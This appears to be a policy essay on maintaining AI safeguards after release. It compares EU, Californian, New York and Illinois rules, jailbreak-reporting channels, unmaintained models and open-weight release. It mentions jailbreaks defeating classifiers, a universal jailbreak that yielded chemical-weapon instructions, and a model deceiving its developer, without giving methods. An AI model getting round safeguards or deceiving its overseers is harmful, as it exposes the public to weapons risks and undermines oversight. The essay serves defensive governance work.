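Defences outside a model and safeguards on a served model can both be repaired after the model's release, but only if somebody has the job and the money to do it. Suppose, with invented figures, that searching for jailbreaks, retraining classifiers and reviewing alarms costs $5 million a year for one model, however many people use it. While the model earns $100 million a year, upkeep takes 5% of revenue. Once most customers have moved to its successor and revenue has fallen to $4 million, upkeep costs more than the model earns. The company then has a reason to let the protection lapse, unless it has a duty to continue or shuts the model down.

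### Applying a safeguard and keeping it effective

If a company is required only to apply a safeguard, it can meet that duty on the day it releases the model. A duty to keep the safeguard effective lasts as long as people can use the model, and the company can breach it without changing anything, because attackers get better at bypassing safeguards.

Companies' own promises are mostly of the first kind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety frameworks of twelve developers as of December 2025. OpenAI promised not to deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it had sufficiently minimised the risks. Amazon promised to "apply appropriate safeguards" once tests showed that a model had crossed a threshold. xAI listed metrics and procedures that it "may utilize".

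All twelve frameworks covered safeguards for deployed models and described how the company would update its policy. Nine specified when or how often to run evaluations, which often continue after deployment. But these evaluations mainly measure whether a model is approaching a dangerous capability. A company could repeat them every month and still not notice that attackers had learned to get past a classifier, because the model's abilities might not have changed.

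### What the rules require after release

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies can meet these duties by following the Act's voluntary Code of Practice or in another way. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's enforcement powers, which include recalling models, start on August 2, 2026.

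The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking, taking into account how the company releases the model. The company must also send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe the explanation no longer holds. It must reassess its whole framework every 12 months, or sooner if safeguards have become "materially less effective". This comes close to a duty to keep safeguards working. Senior management must also oversee whether the people responsible have enough staff, money and computing power.

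However, a weak point in the Code is that a company can skip the update it normally makes every six months to the reports on its most capable models if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed. A safeguard can become much less effective in that time. The frozen detector that Piet and colleagues tested missed more than 25 times as many jailbreaks after nine months. The company would still have a general duty to update its reports, but only once it had grounds to think something was wrong, and whether it finds those grounds depends heavily on how closely it monitors the model. The Code requires monitoring after release but leaves the amount largely to the company's judgement.

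Three US states have passed laws on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) came first. New York's governor signed the final version of its law in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed in July. Most of the duties fall on developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it every year. The table draws on the legal texts for the EU, California and New York (New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). For Illinois, it draws on a law firm's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026).

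| | EU Code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework review | Yearly, or sooner if safeguards weaken | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly |
| New report on a released model | When its safety explanation fails; every six months for top models, with exceptions | When substantially modified | When substantially modified | When substantially modified |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
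| Outside check | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Company describes its use of third parties | Company describes its use of third parties | Yearly audit from 2028 |

The state laws require less of companies after a model's release than the Code does. If a model stays the same while its classifier gets weaker, the company doesn't have to publish a new report. A jailbreak usually isn't a reportable incident either, because in California and New York a "critical safety incident" involves actual harm, unless the model deceives its developer in a way that greatly raises the risk. Even the theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury.

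Illinois goes further by requiring an independent auditor to check each year whether the company has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, and to explain every deviation. An audit could catch a company that had promised weekly jailbreak tests and stopped running them, but not one that had never promised any. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In the invented example, the maximum first penalty would be a fifth of the annual cost of upkeep, so the bad publicity from a failed audit may matter more than the fine.

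### Promises that companies can change

A developer can change the safety framework that binds it. Under the California and New York laws, a developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so it can weaken a promise as long as it does so publicly. The EU Code also requires the developer to keep its framework at least state-of-the-art, which makes weakening it harder to justify.

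*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. That is a good reason not to write a particular classifier into law, but a weaker reason to leave out a general duty to keep safeguards effective, because that duty would not need rewriting each time the technology changed.

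A company can also drop a protective practice soon after introducing it. Anthropic, for example, lifted its data retention requirement for eligible business customers before the replacement was ready, reportedly because customers objected. Since Anthropic announced the change and built a replacement, this was a gap in protection more than an abandoned promise. Still, it shows that resistance to upkeep can come from the people a safeguard burdens. The requirement reduced customers' privacy, while most of the benefit went to people who might otherwise have been attacked.

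Sometimes outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept its promise. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta released what were then its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment against its safety framework. Meta had not committed to publishing one in that framework.

### Reporting a failure from outside

People outside a company often find a safeguard's failures first, as Amazon's researchers did with Claude Fable 5. AI Frontiers reports that in August 2026 only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. For weapons-related jailbreaks, both ran reward programmes that admitted selected researchers and required them to sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement covered even jailbreaks it had already fixed. If a jailbreak also worked on another company's model, it was unclear whether the researcher could warn that company.

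Other reporting routes were worse. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, who co-wrote the article with Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak. He included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. Google preferred reports made through forms inside its products, but the forms had no place to describe how a jailbreak worked. Google argued that fixing such problems takes long-term work across many disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

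Companies have a legitimate reason for secrecy, because publishing a working jailbreak before the fix is ready would help attackers. This justifies a delay but not permanent silence. Companies may also have a less respectable motive, which is to avoid lawsuits. Legal scholars have warned that a written record of a risk could help someone sue the developer for negligence, which gives the developer a reason to leave reports unanswered. The article offers no direct evidence that any company has done this, and both its authors look for jailbreaks, so they would benefit from better terms.

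After the government's order on Fable 5, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks that avoids most of these problems. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and the channel doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want all developers to open such channels year-round and publish how they grade reports. They also propose an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated the repair of software flaws since 1988. The clearinghouse would receive jailbreaks, grade them against one standard, alert every affected company at once and allow publication after a limited period. FLARE-AI, a tool that university researchers released in July 2026, already sends reports into CERT/CC's process,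 but developers don't have to respond.

The clearinghouse would also publish the number of jailbreaks and how long each company took to fix them. These are roughly the figures needed to calculate how much of the time a system is exposed, and at present only the developer knows them.

The law gives some protection to people who report failures. All three state laws require some way of reporting serious incidents, but a jailbreak that a researcher finds before anyone is hurt generally doesn't count as one. California and Illinois also protect employees who disclose certain dangers or violations. Under the EU Code, companies may not retaliate against independent evaluators who follow set conditions, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. That is much better than an indefinite agreement, but these protections are written for evaluators with arranged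 access, so a hobbyist who finds a jailbreak may not qualify.

Reports are more useful if companies have to show how they acted on them. GovAI recommends that a common standard for biological safeguards include how a developer reassesses and updates its safeguards after new findings. Developers would also specify how the requirements get stricter as a model becomes more helpful to someone building a weapon, even within one capability tier. The proposal outlines "safeguard levels" that would combine results for the model, access controls and monitoring. Most current evaluations mainly test the model, so they could fail to detect that a developer has lost the team that reviews its alerts.

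### Models without a maintainer

Older models get less attention while they are still in service. Under the EU Code, a model drops out of the six-monthly reporting schedule once it is no longer among its developer's most capable, even if thousands of businesses still use it. The developer must still assess the model continuously, but has no fixed deadline for doing so. If nobody will pay for upkeep, the safest default is to switch the model off. The Code lists withdrawal among the possible responses to unacceptable risk.

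After a developer withdraws a model, the Code's duty to secure the weights continues until the developer securely deletes them or publishes them for download. The duty doesn't apply if an open-weight model with greater capabilities already exists. This makes some sense, since a thief could download the better model. But general capability is a crude measure, and an old model trained without a biology filter might provide biology information that the newer open one can't.

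Companies that shrink or close are a harder problem. Because the state laws define a large developer by the previous year's revenue, a company that earned $600 million in 2027 and $400 million in 2028 would lose most of its duties in 2029, when it would also be most likely to cut its safety staff. It would still have to report serious incidents, but California and New York would no longer require it to maintain a framework.

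Responsibility for safeguards can also lapse when a model is sold. California defines a frontier developer as someone who trained a frontier model or started to. If a buyer takes over the whole company, the company that trained the model still exists and keeps its duties. If the buyer acquires only the weights from a bankrupt developer and runs the model without retraining it, the definition doesn't seem to cover the buyer. Illinois requires large developers to file a new disclosure statement when a model changes owners, as Levi and colleagues explain. This helps officials find the new owner, but it doesn't transfer the old owner's jailbreak collection, safety data or staff. A sale contract could require the transfer of all three, and a regulator could make that a condition of keeping the model online.

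Copies of an open-weight model have many owners, but usually nobody maintains them. A business that fine-tunes one uses far too little computing power to count as a frontier developer under California's law. The original developer could try to require upkeep through the licence, but licences are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite as an example the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

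### A higher bar for open release

Özcan and colleagues conclude that developers should open a model's weights only when there is credible evidence that they can effectively mitigate its risks. This requirement can follow from applying the same standard to open and served models, even though it looks stricter for open ones, because only the developer of a served model can count on later repairs to meet that standard.

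The main objection is that almost no capable model could pass, because current safeguards in open weights are so easy to remove. The higher bar would therefore in effect ban the open release of models with dangerous abilities, at least for now, and the public would lose the benefits of openness. Safety research would also suffer, because outside researchers needed to download and attack the models to show that tamper-resistant safeguards fail.

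The economic benefits are harder to estimate. Özcan and colleagues cite a study's estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, and count nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on GitHub in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before. They acknowledge that evidence on advanced open-weight models is limited. Much of the benefit may come from models that a higher bar wouldn't affect, such as small models for summarising documents, which don't need safeguards that can withstand a weapons programme. Model sizes vary widely even among the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025, where some were about 400 times larger than others.

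Another objection is that restricting releases in one country won't stop them elsewhere. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, and one developer can publish a model that another considers too dangerous. If an equally capable model is already available without safeguards, withholding a second one adds very little protection and deprives people of its benefits.

This objection is strong against a permanent bar for every advanced model, but much weaker for the first open-weight model with a particular dangerous ability. Before that release, attackers have no open substitute, and afterwards nobody can withdraw the copies. A higher bar is most justified for that first release, even if the delay is only a few months, provided that defenders use the time. During the delay, the developer can give vetted researchers supervised access to the weights, which preserves some of the research benefit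 but not the freedom to run and adapt the model without permission. Once the ability is widely available, the case for keeping the bar depends on what a further release would add.
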